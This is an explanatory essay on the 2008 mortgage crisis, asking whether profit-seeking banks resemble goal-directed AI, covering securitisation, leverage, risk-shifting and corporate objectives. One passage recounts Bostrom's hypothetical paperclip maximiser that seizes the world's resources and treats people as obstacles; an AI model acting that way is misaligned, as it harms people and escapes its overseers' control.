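# What the 2008 mortgage crisis shows about profit-maximising organisations as models of goal-directed AI

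## The mortgage crisis and the comparison with AI

The subprime mortgage crisis began in 2007 as a collapse in the market for risky American home loans, and by September 2008 it had grown into a panic across the world's banking system. A subprime mortgage is a home loan to someone with a poor credit history, usually at a higher interest rate than safer borrowers pay. Banks and investors around the world held securities whose value depended on these loans. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, several of the largest financial firms in the United States failed or survived only with public money.

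Several writers argue that a company already behaves like a machine with one fixed goal, profit, and that its misconduct previews what an AI system with a badly chosen goal might do. The banks of 2008 are a good test of this comparison because their goal looks simple, they did enormous damage (including to themselves), and investigators later published their emails, pay plans and testimony.

### One mortgage, from broker to bank

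A broker who arranged a $400,000 subprime loan in June 2006 would typically have earned about $10,000. Richard Bitner (2010), a former subprime lender who testified to the official inquiry into the crisis, put the usual commission at 2% to 3% of the loan. The borrower paid part of this as a fee, and the lender paid the rest as a reward for selling a rate above the going one. Where the going rate was 9%, a broker who sold 10.25% earned 2% of the loan from the lender. The broker lent none of the money and lost nothing if the borrower defaulted. Bitner's firm judged more than 70% of the files that brokers sent it from 2003 to 2005 to be in some way deceptive, fraudulent or misleading.

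The lender funds the loan, mostly with borrowed money. *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the 2011 report by Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, traces one batch of thousands of loans. New Century, a large subprime lender in California, made them mostly with money from eight banks and securities firms. It repaid that money about two months later, in August 2006, when Citigroup bought the batch at a premium. This business could be very profitable. Bitner's firm grossed four to five points when it sold a loan, or $16,000 to $20,000 on a $400,000 loan.

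After New Century sold a loan, it had to deal with a default only in some cases. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008) explain in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* that the lender typically gave guarantees about the borrower and about its own checks, and generally had to buy back problem loans that breached those guarantees.

Citigroup turned the batch into a mortgage-backed security by pooling the loans and selling investors claims on the payments, a process called securitisation. The contract for the sale, Citigroup Mortgage Loan Trust's *Underwriting Agreement* (2006), is dated 12 September. Citigroup divided the claims, about $946 million in all, into slices called tranches. Borrowers' payments go to the top tranche first, and losses hit the bottom tranche first.

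| Slice | Size | Share of pool | Interest above the interbank lending rate | Who bought it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, rated AAA | $737.0 million | 78% | 0.04 to 0.24 points | Fannie Mae (a government-backed mortgage company), banks and funds worldwide |
| Middle, rated AA+ down to BB | $195.9 million | 21% | 0.29 to 2.50 points | Investment funds, a few banks and, for the lower ratings, mostly CDOs |
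| Bottom, unrated | $13.3 million | 1% | No set rate | Citigroup and Capmark, a finance company |

Suppose the borrower defaults and selling the house leaves a loss of $100,000. The bottom slice would absorb it, and could absorb 133 such losses in total (somewhat more in practice, since surplus interest on the loans also covered some). Investors at the top would lose nothing until losses exceeded what the slices below them could absorb, about $209 million, or some 2,100 defaults of this size. This protection was used to justify an AAA rating. The rating agencies, which grade debt by its risk of default, collected their fees from the deal's arranger rather than from the investors who relied on the rating. An arranger normally earned a percentage of the sale, but here Citigroup instead kept part of the bottom slice, which would pay well only if the loans performed well.

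The lower-rated middle slices were hard to sell, so bankers created collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, to buy them. A CDO is a security built from other debt securities and divided into its own slices, which absorb losses in a set order. *The CDO Machine*, the next chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, follows part of an A-rated slice of Citigroup's pool into a CDO called Kleros Real Estate Funding III. The Swiss bank UBS arranged it and filled the rest of the CDO with junior slices of other mortgage pools. Arrangers argued, and the rating agencies agreed, that if one pool went bad, another was unlikely to go bad at the same time. On that reasoning, most of a CDO made from BBB-rated slices could be rated AAA. The managers, arrangers and agencies all collected fees based on the dollar volume of what they sold. Other CDOs then bought at least half of the Kleros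 slices rated below AAA.

Bankers treated the super-senior tranche, the slice of a CDO that takes losses last, as almost riskless. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS often kept these slices on their own books. When outside investors grew nervous in mid-2006, banks created new CDOs to buy the hard-to-sell pieces of earlier ones and supplied most of the money themselves, according to ProPublica.

The reasoning about separate pools was wrong. Subprime borrowers defaulted in large numbers in many regions at once, the BBB claims failed together, and losses reached the slices that were supposed to be protected. According to the Commission, the greatest losses fell on the big CDO arrangers and on insurers such as American International Group (AIG), which had promised for a fee to cover losses on CDOs. The firms that ran the process were left with much of the worst debt, so the familiar story that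 banks knowingly passed bad loans to others can be only part of the truth.

### From the peak in house prices to September 2008

American lenders made $190 billion of subprime loans in 2001 and $600 billion in 2006, according to Ashcraft and Schuermann. The value of subprime mortgage securities issued rose from 46% of that year's subprime lending in 2001 to 75% in 2006. Subprime loans made up 23.5% of all new mortgages in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

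Rising house prices had hidden the weakness of these loans. Duca explains in *Subprime Mortgage Crisis* that a borrower who could not pay would sell the house at a gain or borrow more against its higher value, and either way the lender recorded no loss. When prices stopped rising, borrowers could no longer do either.

- April 2006: US house prices peak.
- April 2007: New Century files for bankruptcy.
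- July 2007: Moody's, the largest rating agency, downgrades mortgage securities en masse, including three slices of the New Century pool that Citigroup had sold less than a year before.
- August 2007: investors grow wary of short-term debt with mortgages behind it, which many lenders and banks depended on for cash.
- 16 March 2008: JPMorgan Chase takes over the investment bank Bear Stearns, with loan guarantees from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.
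- 7 September 2008: the US Treasury takes control of Fannie Mae and its sister company Freddie Mac.
- 15 September 2008: the investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy, and the next day the Federal Reserve steps in to support AIG.

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson then asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the financial system, and got it on a second vote. House prices kept falling until 2011, when they were on average over a fifth lower than in early 2007, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*.

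Econlib, an economics reference site, treats New Century's early failure as a sign of mistaken beliefs, since the company thought it had passed its risk to others, yet was among the first lenders to go under. The buy-back guarantees were one way the losses could return to the lender. But National Mortgage News reported that a court-appointed investigator found New Century had understated its reserve for buy-back claims by as much as 1000% in the third quarter of 2006. An error that large could come from wishful thinking or concealment, so the bankruptcy alone is not enough to establish what its managers knew.

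### The official verdict

Six of the ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission signed its main conclusions in January 2011, and the other four dissented. The majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that failures of governance and risk management at large financial firms were a key cause. "Too often, risk management became risk justification," they wrote. They reported that senior managers at AIG did not know the terms and risks of its mortgage-related contracts, and that Merrill Lynch's top management was surprised to learn how many super-senior securities the firm held. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a multibillion-dollar position in highly rated mortgage securities would not have caught his attention.

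The majority found that firms too often paid people for quick deals and short-term gains, with a large payoff if a bet succeeded and a limited penalty if it failed. They said this was true at every level, from the boardroom to the mortgage broker.

The majority's third charge was excessive borrowing. Leverage is a firm's assets divided by its equity, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses first. A bank with $30 of assets for each $1 of equity has leverage of 30, so a fall of about 3.3% in the value of its assets wipes out its shareholders. The majority judged that the five big investment banks were operating with extraordinarily thin equity, and that much of their debt fell due overnight, so they needed lenders to renew it every day.

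The majority wrote that nobody in the mortgage chain had enough of their own money at stake, but also reported that the arranging banks held positions large enough to ruin them. Both can be true if the banks bore the losses but the people making the decisions received their bonuses before those losses arrived. Whether that happened depends on how people inside each firm were paid and what they believed, and the answer matters a great deal for any comparison with AI.

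### The company as a machine with one goal

The comparison is older than the current wave of AI products. Later writers cite the version that the science fiction writer Charles Stross gave in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. Boing Boing (2017) summarised his argument as saying that corporations are "slow AIs" that show what happens when people build machines to pursue one kind of growth above every moral consideration. The same article credits the writer Ted Chiang with a similar view. Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, presented the idea again to readers in education.

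The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system with the task of making as many paperclips as possible. It takes over the world's resources and comes to treat human beings as an obstacle. O'Reilly (2023), a technology publisher, argues in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* that such maximisers already exist, because companies work under a "master objective" of raising profits and shareholder value. O'Reilly adds that executives and directors are supposed to restrain the company, but their stock options give them the same reward as it has.

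O'Reilly's examples of corporate harm are oil, drug, food and internet companies, which mostly made money while other people bore the damage. The banks are a harder case, because profit-seeking alone doesn't readily explain why a company would bankrupt itself. Some people also object to treating a company as a single agent.

In AI research, objective specification is the task of stating a goal for a system so that pursuing it produces what the designers want. This is easy to get wrong. A new gardener told to remove everything that isn't grass may remove the homeowner's roses. People often can't measure what they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A diner who can't taste the food in advance, for example, may choose a restaurant by its average star rating. Goodhart's law, from economics, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once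 people are rewarded for changing it. If the restaurant starts giving a free dessert for every five-star review, its rating will go up even though the food is no better.

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when theirs differ and you cannot see everything they do. Car owners face it when they let a mechanic decide which repairs the car needs. Ashcraft and Schuermann found the same problem in the mortgage chain, where asset managers chose securities for investors and might not put enough effort into the choice.

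### How to tell whether a bank fits the description

A fixed-goal optimiser keeps one objective and chooses the available action it expects to serve that objective best. Goal-directed AI is a looser term for an AI system whose behaviour is best predicted by assuming that it pursues an aim across varied situations. A bank could resemble a goal-directed AI without being a fixed-goal optimiser.

If a bank was a fixed-goal optimiser, its goal should have been stable. Executives who chased profit one year and market share the next had no single goal. The whole organisation, including loan officers and traders, should also have worked towards the same goal as the board.

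An optimiser acts on what it expects, so a profit-maximising lender should have changed its conduct when new evidence changed its expectations. Countrywide, the largest mortgage lender of the boom, kept making certain loans after its chief executive warned colleagues in writing that they could bring "financial and reputational catastrophe". The company may have failed to respond to the evidence, or somebody there may have thought the gamble worth taking.

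Finally, we should be able to predict an organisation's conduct from its goal. This is the most demanding of the four marks, and the easiest to mistakenly think has been met in hindsight. If the pursuit of profit explains equally well why one bank bought mortgage securities in 2006 and another sold them, then the goal didn't predict either choice, and the difference is explained entirely by what the two banks believed.

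Four explanations of the banks' conduct are in play, and more than one may be true of the same bank:

1. The bank faithfully pursued an objective that was itself wrong.
2. Its staff pursued goals of their own, such as this year's bonus, at the bank's expense.
3. Its decision-makers held wrong beliefs, above all about house prices, and would have acted differently had they known better.
4. Banks that each made a defensible choice produced, through their dealings with one another, a collapse that none of them intended.

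## What the banks were trying to maximise

A bank can only have faithfully pursued the wrong objective if it had an objective. Economists and judges have disagreed for decades about what a large company's goal is or should be, and the banks' executives announced targets that didn't obviously add up to one goal.

### The case for a single goal

Shareholder primacy is the view that managers should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Its best-known defence, the economist Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), argues that shareholders own the company and the executive works for them, so the executive should do what they want, which will generally be to make as much money as possible. On this view, an executive who holds down prices to help fight inflation is giving away other people's money. Friedman compares this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it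 without being elected. He also doubts that the executive would be good at fighting inflation, since running a company doesn't make anyone an expert on it.

Friedman's rule is narrower than "maximise profit". Money is the goal only because owners usually want it, and the founders of a hospital may want something else. The executive must also obey the law and "ethical custom", and compete "without deception or fraud". A subprime lender that followed this rule would have turned away most of the loan applications that brokers sent to Bitner's firm. But the rule still allows an honest bet that ruins the company.

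The financial economist Michael Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argued that it is logically impossible to maximise more than one quantity at once. A lender's board might tell its managers to maximise both profit and market share. Cutting the interest rate by a quarter of a point would raise market share but lower profit, and the managers cannot tell whether to make the cut unless the board decides how much profit a point of market share is worth. Jensen concluded that purposeful behaviour needs a single measure of success, and proposed the company's total market value, counting its debt as well as its shares.

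This logic is sound, but it doesn't show that the single objective should be market value. A board could decide that each point of market share is worth $50 million and tell managers to maximise profit plus that amount, which would also be a single objective. Jensen prefers market value because, he argues, society does best when every company maximises it, provided that there are no monopolies and no externalities (costs or benefits that fall on outsiders). The failure of a large bank does enormous harm to outsiders, so the condition about externalities did not hold for the banks of 2008. Jensen was also describing how managers ought to run a company, so his argument does not rule out a bank that never settled how to trade one goal against another, though it would be muddled by his standard.

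### What shareholders want

The legal scholar Lynn Stout argues in *The Shareholder Value Myth* that shareholders have no single interest for a company to serve. Some hold a share for a few weeks and care about today's price, while others are saving for a retirement decades away. Some own shares in hundreds of companies and worry about how one company's actions affect the others. Many would give up some profit for ethical conduct. In Stout's view, a board that maximises today's share price serves only the shareholders who are impatient, undiversified and without conscience.

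Stout thinks this often hurts shareholders themselves. Her main example is the oil company BP, which cut safety costs before a drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Each day of delay on the well cost about $1 million, while BP's shareholders lost nearly $100 billion after the accident. Stout calls the gamble foolish even from BP's perspective.

Whether BP was foolish to skip safety procedures depends on the odds. Suppose that following every procedure would have delayed the well by a year, at a cost of $365 million. Skipping them would still have saved money on average if it added less than about 0.37 percentage points to the chance of a $100 billion loss. BP's managers may have been bad at maximising shareholder value, or they may have been trying to maximise it and thought a blowout was less likely than that. Both explanations are also possible for every bank that bought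 mortgage securities in 2006.

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept that many companies should serve their shareholders, but deny that market value measures what shareholders want. In their model, a company chooses between a clean plan and a dirty one. Suppose the dirty plan earns $100 million and does $50 million of damage to outsiders, while the clean plan earns $80 million and does none. The dirty plan gives the company a higher market value. But when shareholders vote, each subtracts some fraction of the damage from the profit, depending on how much they care about outsiders. Anyone who counts more than 40% of the damage will vote for the clean plan, because 40% of $50 million is $20 million, the difference in profit between the plans.

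Friedman could reply that the company should take the extra $20 million and let shareholders give it to the victims if they wish. Hart and Zingales agree that this works for corporate charity, where a shareholder can write the same cheque as the company, but say it fails when the company can cause harm that individuals can't cheaply undo. For example, Walmart might do more good by not selling the high-capacity magazines used in mass shootings than its shareholders could do by spending the profits on gun control. A banking panic looks like another such case, since no donation by Citigroup's shareholders could have restarted the credit markets in September 2008.

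Hart and Zingales also assume that people feel responsible only for decisions in which they take part. Someone who would vote against the dirty plan will therefore still pay full price for shares in a company that has already adopted it, and the share price will not reflect that person's objection. If they are right, the share price is a flawed proxy even for shareholders' own wishes. This probably mattered less in 2006 than it does for guns or pollution, because most shareholders did not foresee the damage and so could hardly have voted against it.

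### What the law required

Legal scholars disagree about whether American law makes profit the goal of a company. *New Thinking on "Shareholder Primacy"* (Stout, 2012) argues that the law gives directors wide discretion to sacrifice shareholders' wealth, and that market forces constrain them only at the margin. Those who disagree usually cite Dodge v. Ford Motor Co. (1919), in which Michigan's supreme court ordered Ford to pay its shareholders a large dividend and declared that a business exists primarily for their profit. *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (Bainbridge, 2022) defends the case's place in law courses. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) also says that court rulings have helped keep shareholder value as the standard.

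Judges can endorse a goal and still decline to enforce it, so there is less conflict here than it seems. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision was best for the company. Anyone who sues them must overcome that presumption. The judge examines how the directors reached the decision, not whether it was a good one.

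Citigroup's shareholders tested this rule after the bank's subprime losses by suing its directors and officers in Delaware, where Citigroup is incorporated, alleging that they had ignored warnings while pursuing short-term profit. The shareholders said Citigroup had about $55 billion at risk in subprime mortgages, including $43 billion of super-senior CDO slices. They said it had also given buyers of some CDOs the right to sell them back at their original value, so risk it appeared to have sold could return. The warnings they listed included a May 2005 newspaper column about a housing bubble, the subprime lender Ameriquest's closure of all 229 of its retail offices in May 2006, and another lender's bankruptcy in February 2007.

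The judge, William Chandler, dismissed this claim in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). To make the directors personally liable, the shareholders needed specific facts pointing to bad faith, such as evidence that directors knew they were neglecting their duties. The shareholders accepted that Citigroup had procedures for monitoring risk, and its audit and risk committee had met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. Chandler held that public signs of a worsening market showed at most that the directors had made bad business decisions. Citigroup's charter also shielded them from personal liability for honest carelessness.

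Chandler reasoned that even a well-judged risk can lead to a huge loss, and that a court looking back can almost never tell whether the risk was well judged. If judges punished directors for losses, directors would stop taking the risks that earn shareholders a return. He added in a footnote that if directors were liable for failing to foresee the crash, shareholders could equally sue them for failing to bet on it.

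The only claim Chandler did not dismiss was that the board had wasted the company's money by approving a multimillion-dollar package for Charles Prince when he retired as chief executive in November 2007. Chandler was ruling before any trial on whether the suit could proceed, so his decision is not evidence of what Citigroup's directors knew or were trying to achieve.

Delaware's courts have been clearer about whose losses directors may ignore. A Meta shareholder argued that because most investors own shares in many companies, directors should not enrich one company at the expense of the whole economy. Travis Laster (2024), the judge in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, rejected this. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, and wrote that American courts had taken this approach since the first half of the nineteenth century. On that reading, Citigroup's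 directors in 2006 had no duty to consider how a collapse of the bank would affect their shareholders' other investments.

The law therefore expected directors to act for their own company's shareholders and prohibited disloyalty and fraud, but it let them choose between growth and caution. A bank could have stayed out of the subprime boom without breaking the law. If anything forced banks to maximise profit, it was more likely pressure from investors. Friedman expected such pressure to work because an executive who neglected profit would be fired, either by the shareholders or by a buyer who took over the company after its share price fell.

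### The targets that banks set

This pressure had grown by the time of the boom. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission observed that many Wall Street firms had changed from fairly staid private partnerships into public companies that took larger and more varied risks. Executives of public companies set targets to impress outside shareholders.

The targets differed from bank to bank. Deutsche Bank, under its chief executive Josef Ackermann, aimed for a 25% pre-tax return on equity, which is yearly profit divided by shareholders' equity. A bank can raise this ratio by borrowing more as well as by earning more. Lehman Brothers aimed to increase its revenue by 13% a year, according to Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner in its bankruptcy. Merrill Lynch's target was its rank among arrangers of CDOs. When its head of CDOs left in 2006, an executive told the remaining staff to do "whatever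 it takes" to become the largest, according to former employees cited in *The CDO Machine*.

None of these targets is profit, but each could be a means to it. For example, a bank that arranges more CDOs than anyone else may attract more clients. To find out what a bank was ultimately trying to maximise, we need a case where meeting the target and making money required different actions.

Countrywide may be such a case. Its chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, wanted 30% to 40% of the American mortgage market, far more than any lender had ever held. Countrywide estimated that its share rose from 11.4% at the end of 2003 to 15.7% in September 2006, according to International Business Times' *Countrywide's Mozilo charged with fraud*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, alleged in 2009 that Countrywide had achieved this with a "supermarket" strategy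 of loosening its lending rules to match any product a competitor offered. A lender that does this consistently will end up with the standards of its most lenient rival for each type of loan.

A profit-maximiser could easily have wanted a larger market share in 2003, since a big lender spreads its fixed costs over more loans. By 2006 much of the remaining business was in loans that were likely to go bad, and a lender that valued market share only for the profit it brought might have let rivals have them. The SEC alleged that Mozilo and two other executives knew that the loans were getting riskier and that defaults would rise. (Mozilo settled the case in 2010 without admitting wrongdoing.)

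This may have been a way to pursue profit, though it looks like pursuing market share for its own sake. The SEC also accused the executives of hiding how much Countrywide depended on selling its subprime loans to investors. As long as those investors kept buying, a risky loan could be profitable for Countrywide even if the borrower later defaulted. The plan failed when investors stopped buying. In July 2008 Bank of America bought Countrywide for $2.5 billion, less than a tenth of what the company had been worth in early 2007.

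Other banks are even harder to describe as having one goal. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, changed its strategy during the boom, and UBS pursued conflicting goals.

### How economists test for profit maximisation

Executives' statements are weak evidence about what a company maximises, so economists prefer to look at its choices. Hal Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, set out a test called the weak axiom of profit maximisation. It requires a record of the firm's plans, meaning the inputs it used and the outputs it made in each period, along with the prices at the time. At each period's prices, the plan that the firm chose must earn at least as much as any other plan on the record would have earned. In symbols:

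p(t) · y(t) ≥ p(t) · y(s), for every pair of periods t and s

Here p(t) is the list of prices in period t, and y(t) is the plan the firm chose in that period, with inputs counted as negative quantities. The profit is the sum of each quantity multiplied by its price.

Suppose a firm's output sells for 10 a unit and its input costs 5 a unit. The firm uses 10 units of input to make 8 units of output. In another year, it used 12 units of input to make 10 units of output.

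| Plan | Input | Output | Revenue at a price of 10 | Cost at a price of 5 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at these prices | 10 | 8 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Chosen in another year | 12 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The firm earned 30 when it could have earned 40, so it fails the test. It might have an excuse, for instance if the larger plan needed a machine it didn't yet own. A firm can also pass without maximising anything. If it repeats the same poor plan every year, it will always pass, because the record contains no better plan to compare it with.

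Banks are particularly hard to test in this way because the profit on a 30-year mortgage depends on whether the borrower repays, which nobody knows when the bank makes the loan. Many mortgage lenders will appear to have wasted money if we value their 2006 loans using the losses of 2008, but they may look like perfect maximisers if we use their own forecasts. The test therefore can't distinguish a bank that wasn't seeking profit from one that sought it with bad forecasts, which is the distinction that matters most for the crisis.

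In *Inside the Black Box*, Allen Berger and Loretta Mester (1997) compared banks with one another by estimating how much a best-practice bank would earn in each bank's circumstances. A bank's profit efficiency is the share of that amount it actually earns, so a bank that makes $6 million where the best would make $10 million has a profit efficiency of 60%. Using data on almost 6,000 American banks from 1990 to 1995, they found that the average bank earned only about half of its potential profit, though it wasted only roughly 13% of its costs.

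This is a large gap for organisations that supposedly do nothing but maximise profit. Part of it may be an artefact, because a bank that makes safer loans or gives better service than the data can show will look inefficient. The sample also consists largely of ordinary commercial banks a decade before the boom, so it is weak evidence about Merrill Lynch or Lehman. And a bank with a low score may still have been trying to maximise profit, just as a chess player who loses half of her games may be trying to win all of them. But the estimates do undermine the idea that competition had already removed every bank that fell well short of the maximum.

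### Good enough profits, and survival in a crisis

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, argued in the 1950s that people rarely maximise because they lack the time and information to compare every option. Instead, they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that qualifies, which Simon called satisficing. Someone who needs a flat within a month will usually take the first decent one. A bank treasurer who wants an AAA-rated security with a slightly higher yield may do the same and not look into the mortgages behind it. Citigroup's chief executive admitted that a multibillion-dollar position in such securities would not have caught his attention, which would fit this explanation.

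In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Richard Cyert and James March (1963) applied a similar idea to whole companies, describing a firm as a coalition of people who want different things. In a mortgage bank, the sales staff might want more loans while the risk managers want fewer defaults. The members of the coalition agree on targets by bargaining. These targets needn't be consistent, and the members deal with them one at a time as problems come up. The bank can then operate for years without anyone setting the trade-off between goals that Jensen thought purposeful behaviour required.

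A satisficer should ease off once it reaches its target, whereas a maximiser keeps going. The big mortgage banks of 2006 did not ease off, which seems to count against Simon's view that firms satisfice, but they could still have been satisficers whose targets kept rising. Cyert and March expected a firm to raise its targets after a success, and to set them partly by looking at similar firms. If every bank aims to match the leader, few will be satisfied for long, and from the outside the group could look much like a group of maximisers.

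*The one-in-a-thousand-day problem*, by Jon Danielsson, describes a different departure from steady profit-seeking. On perhaps 999 days in a thousand, a bank tries to make money by borrowing and lending. On the remaining day, when a crisis breaks out, it tries to survive by ceasing to lend, hoarding cash and accepting large losses in exchange for safety. The first bank to withdraw has the best chance of surviving. When the investment firm Archegos failed to meet its banks' demands for cash, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs acted almost at once and mostly avoided losses. Nomura and Credit Suisse held long meetings and lost about $2 billion and $5.5 billion respectively.

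Danielsson attributes a bank's behaviour both on ordinary days and in crises to the pursuit of shareholder value. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) states the goal as maximising profit subject to not going bankrupt. On an ordinary day bankruptcy is remote, so that condition makes little difference to what the bank does, but in a crisis it can determine what the bank does. A sudden change in a bank's conduct is therefore poor evidence that its goal has changed, and someone who had watched the bank only on ordinary days would have mistaken its goal for profit alone.

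This account is hard to reconcile with how the banks behaved before the crisis. A bank that cared about survival should have protected itself in 2005 or 2006, when raising more equity or borrowing for longer periods would have been comparatively easy. The big investment banks instead ran on very thin equity and on loans that they had to renew every day. Perhaps their executives thought bankruptcy too unlikely to be worth guarding against. Bankers treated super-senior slices as almost riskless, for example, and Citigroup held $43 billion of them. Shareholders in a heavily indebted bank may also not have wanted it to pay much for safety, because they could lose no more than the value of their shares, however much the bank owed.

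## Why shareholder value can favour gambling at an indebted bank

The limit on shareholders' losses matters more at a bank than at most companies, because a bank owes far more relative to its size. Managers who loyally served the shareholders might take gambles that lose money overall, because other people would bear most of the losses. If this happened before 2008, the fault lay in the banks' objective, and better forecasts or more loyal staff would not have helped.

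### Raising the return on equity by borrowing

Return on equity, the ratio that Deutsche Bank wanted to bring to 25%, is the product of two others:

return on equity = return on assets × leverage

Return on assets is yearly profit divided by assets. A bank that earns 1% on its assets with leverage of 12 has a return on equity of 12%. If it borrows until its leverage is 25, and still earns 1% after paying the extra interest, its return on equity rises to 25%, even though its staff are no better at choosing loans. Losses as a share of equity grow in the same proportion.

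Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, called return on equity "skill multiplied by luck" in *Small Lessons from a Big Crisis* (2009). Haldane, Brennan and Madouros (2010), in *The Contribution of the Financial Sector*, attributed virtually all of the rise in major UK banks' return on equity since 2000 to higher leverage. Return on assets, the skill component, was flat or even falling before the crisis. Counting banks' off-balance-sheet commitments, they put the average leverage of the world's major banks at more than 50 at the peak of the boom.

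Haldane also compared 70 global banks at the end of 2007 and found that those with lower returns on assets had higher leverage. He inferred that banks were trying to match their rivals' return on equity, and that those that couldn't earn enough on their assets borrowed more instead. The most leveraged banks later reported the largest write-downs, according to Haldane and colleagues, so their assets were probably not safer. This weakens the more innocent explanation that the banks with low returns held safe assets, which earn less but allow a bank to borrow more prudently.

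A higher return on equity doesn't necessarily make shareholders better off. Borrowing makes their returns higher on average but also riskier, and investors who want that combination can borrow money themselves and buy more shares. The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved that under idealised conditions, a company's mix of debt and equity doesn't affect its total value. A bank that borrowed heavily just to reach a target return on equity may have been pursuing a poor measure of its shareholders' interests. Borrowing can make shareholders richer only if the idealised conditions fail, for example because tax rules favour debt or because somebody else bears some of the losses.

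### Shareholders' equity as an option

A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. The shareholders of an indebted bank have something similar. When the debts fall due, they can pay the creditors and keep the assets, or they can let the bank fail and pay nothing more. If the bank owes $95 billion, then in billions of dollars:

equity = assets − 95, or zero if the assets are worth less than 95

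Suppose this bank has assets of $100 billion, and its managers can take a gamble that is equally likely to leave it with $115 billion or $75 billion.

| $ billion | No gamble | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Average with gamble | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 115 | 75 | 95 | −5 |
| Creditors receive | 95 | 95 | 75 | 85 | −10 |
| Shareholders keep | 5 | 20 | 0 | 10 | +5 |

The gamble loses $5 billion on average, yet it doubles the expected value of the shareholders' stake. The creditors, or whoever has guaranteed their money, expect to lose $10 billion. Economists call it risk-shifting when shareholders keep the gains from a gamble while creditors or taxpayers bear most of the losses.

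If the bank owed only $70 billion, its shareholders would start with $30 billion. The same gamble would leave them with $45 billion or $5 billion, an average of $25 billion, so they would turn it down. They would prefer the gamble only if the debts rose above $85 billion. A fixed-goal optimiser working for shareholders would therefore refuse the gamble at this bank but take it at the more indebted one. Predicting its conduct requires knowing who bears the losses as well as what it is trying to maximise.

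Haldane said in a 2011 lecture that limited liability puts a bank's ownership "in the hands of a volatility junkie", according to *Andy Haldane's proposals for breaking the bankers' doom loop*. Risk-shifting can also look safe, because a position that loses money on average can still make a profit in most years. Suppose the bank with $95 billion of debts could take a position with a 95% chance of earning $1 billion and a 5% chance of losing $25 billion. The position loses $300 million on average, but the expected value of the shareholders' stake rises from $5 billion to $5.7 billion.

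Haldane and colleagues argue that banks took this kind of risk when they bought the senior slices of subprime securities or sold insurance against rare losses. The AIG business that included its mortgage insurance earned $2.3 billion from 2003 to 2006 and lost about $40 billion in 2008. The super-senior slices that Citigroup and Merrill Lynch kept on their books also paid a little extra interest in normal times and lost a great deal in the crash, so their low yield doesn't rule out risk-shifting. But a bank that thought the chance of a loss was practically zero would have bought them too, so the purchase alone doesn't show whether a bank was risk-shifting.

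### Why lenders did not charge for the risk

Lenders who expected the bank to take the gamble, which would yield either $115 billion or $75 billion, would want better terms. They would get back only $75 billion if it failed, so they would need the full $115 billion if it succeeded to break even on their $95 billion. Shareholders would then get nothing in either case. Risk-shifting therefore benefits shareholders only if lenders don't notice the gamble, have already fixed their terms, or expect someone else to cover their losses.

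Ordinary depositors have little reason to worry, because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a government agency, repays them if an American bank fails. It charges banks a premium for this insurance. The legal scholars Armour and Gordon (2014) point out in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* that the premium often doesn't reflect a particular bank's risk of failing. A bank that takes more risk may therefore pay no more for its deposits or their insurance.

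Other lenders have no such insurance, but they may expect the government to rescue a large bank. Armour and Gordon argue that this expectation lowers the interest big banks pay, even without a formal promise, and gives banks a reason to merge until they are too big to fail. Haldane reported that larger banks tended to hold less equity for their size. He suggested that the expectation of rescue was one reason, though international capital rules also let large banks hold less equity on the grounds that they were more diversified.

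This account is less convincing for the big investment banks. They had few insured deposits, and much of their debt fell due overnight, so their lenders could have demanded higher interest or refused to renew their loans on any day. Some lenders may have counted on a rescue, which Bear Stearns' lenders got and Lehman's did not. Others may have thought the banks were safe, or that they could withdraw their money in time. Low interest rates are therefore evidence that lenders relied on the taxpayer only if those lenders understood the risk.

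### What holds a bank back

Gambling is less attractive to shareholders if the bank's future business is valuable, because they lose that business if the bank fails. Suppose that staying open is worth another $12 billion to the shareholders of the bank with $95 billion of debts. Without the gamble, they have $17 billion. With it, they have an even chance of $32 billion or nothing, an average of $16 billion, so they should refuse. In this example, they should refuse whenever the future business is worth more than $10 billion.

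A bank can also lose customers long before it fails. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) note in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* that a bank generally needs a high credit rating to trade derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset), and that too much borrowing would endanger that rating.

Competition weakens this restraint by reducing a bank's future profits. Haldane thought that competition before the crisis lowered returns on assets while raising targets for return on equity. Some regulations may also weaken it. VoxEU's *Bank governance and regulation* explains that barring banks from selling securities or insurance can make a bank less valuable to own, so its owners have less to lose by gambling.

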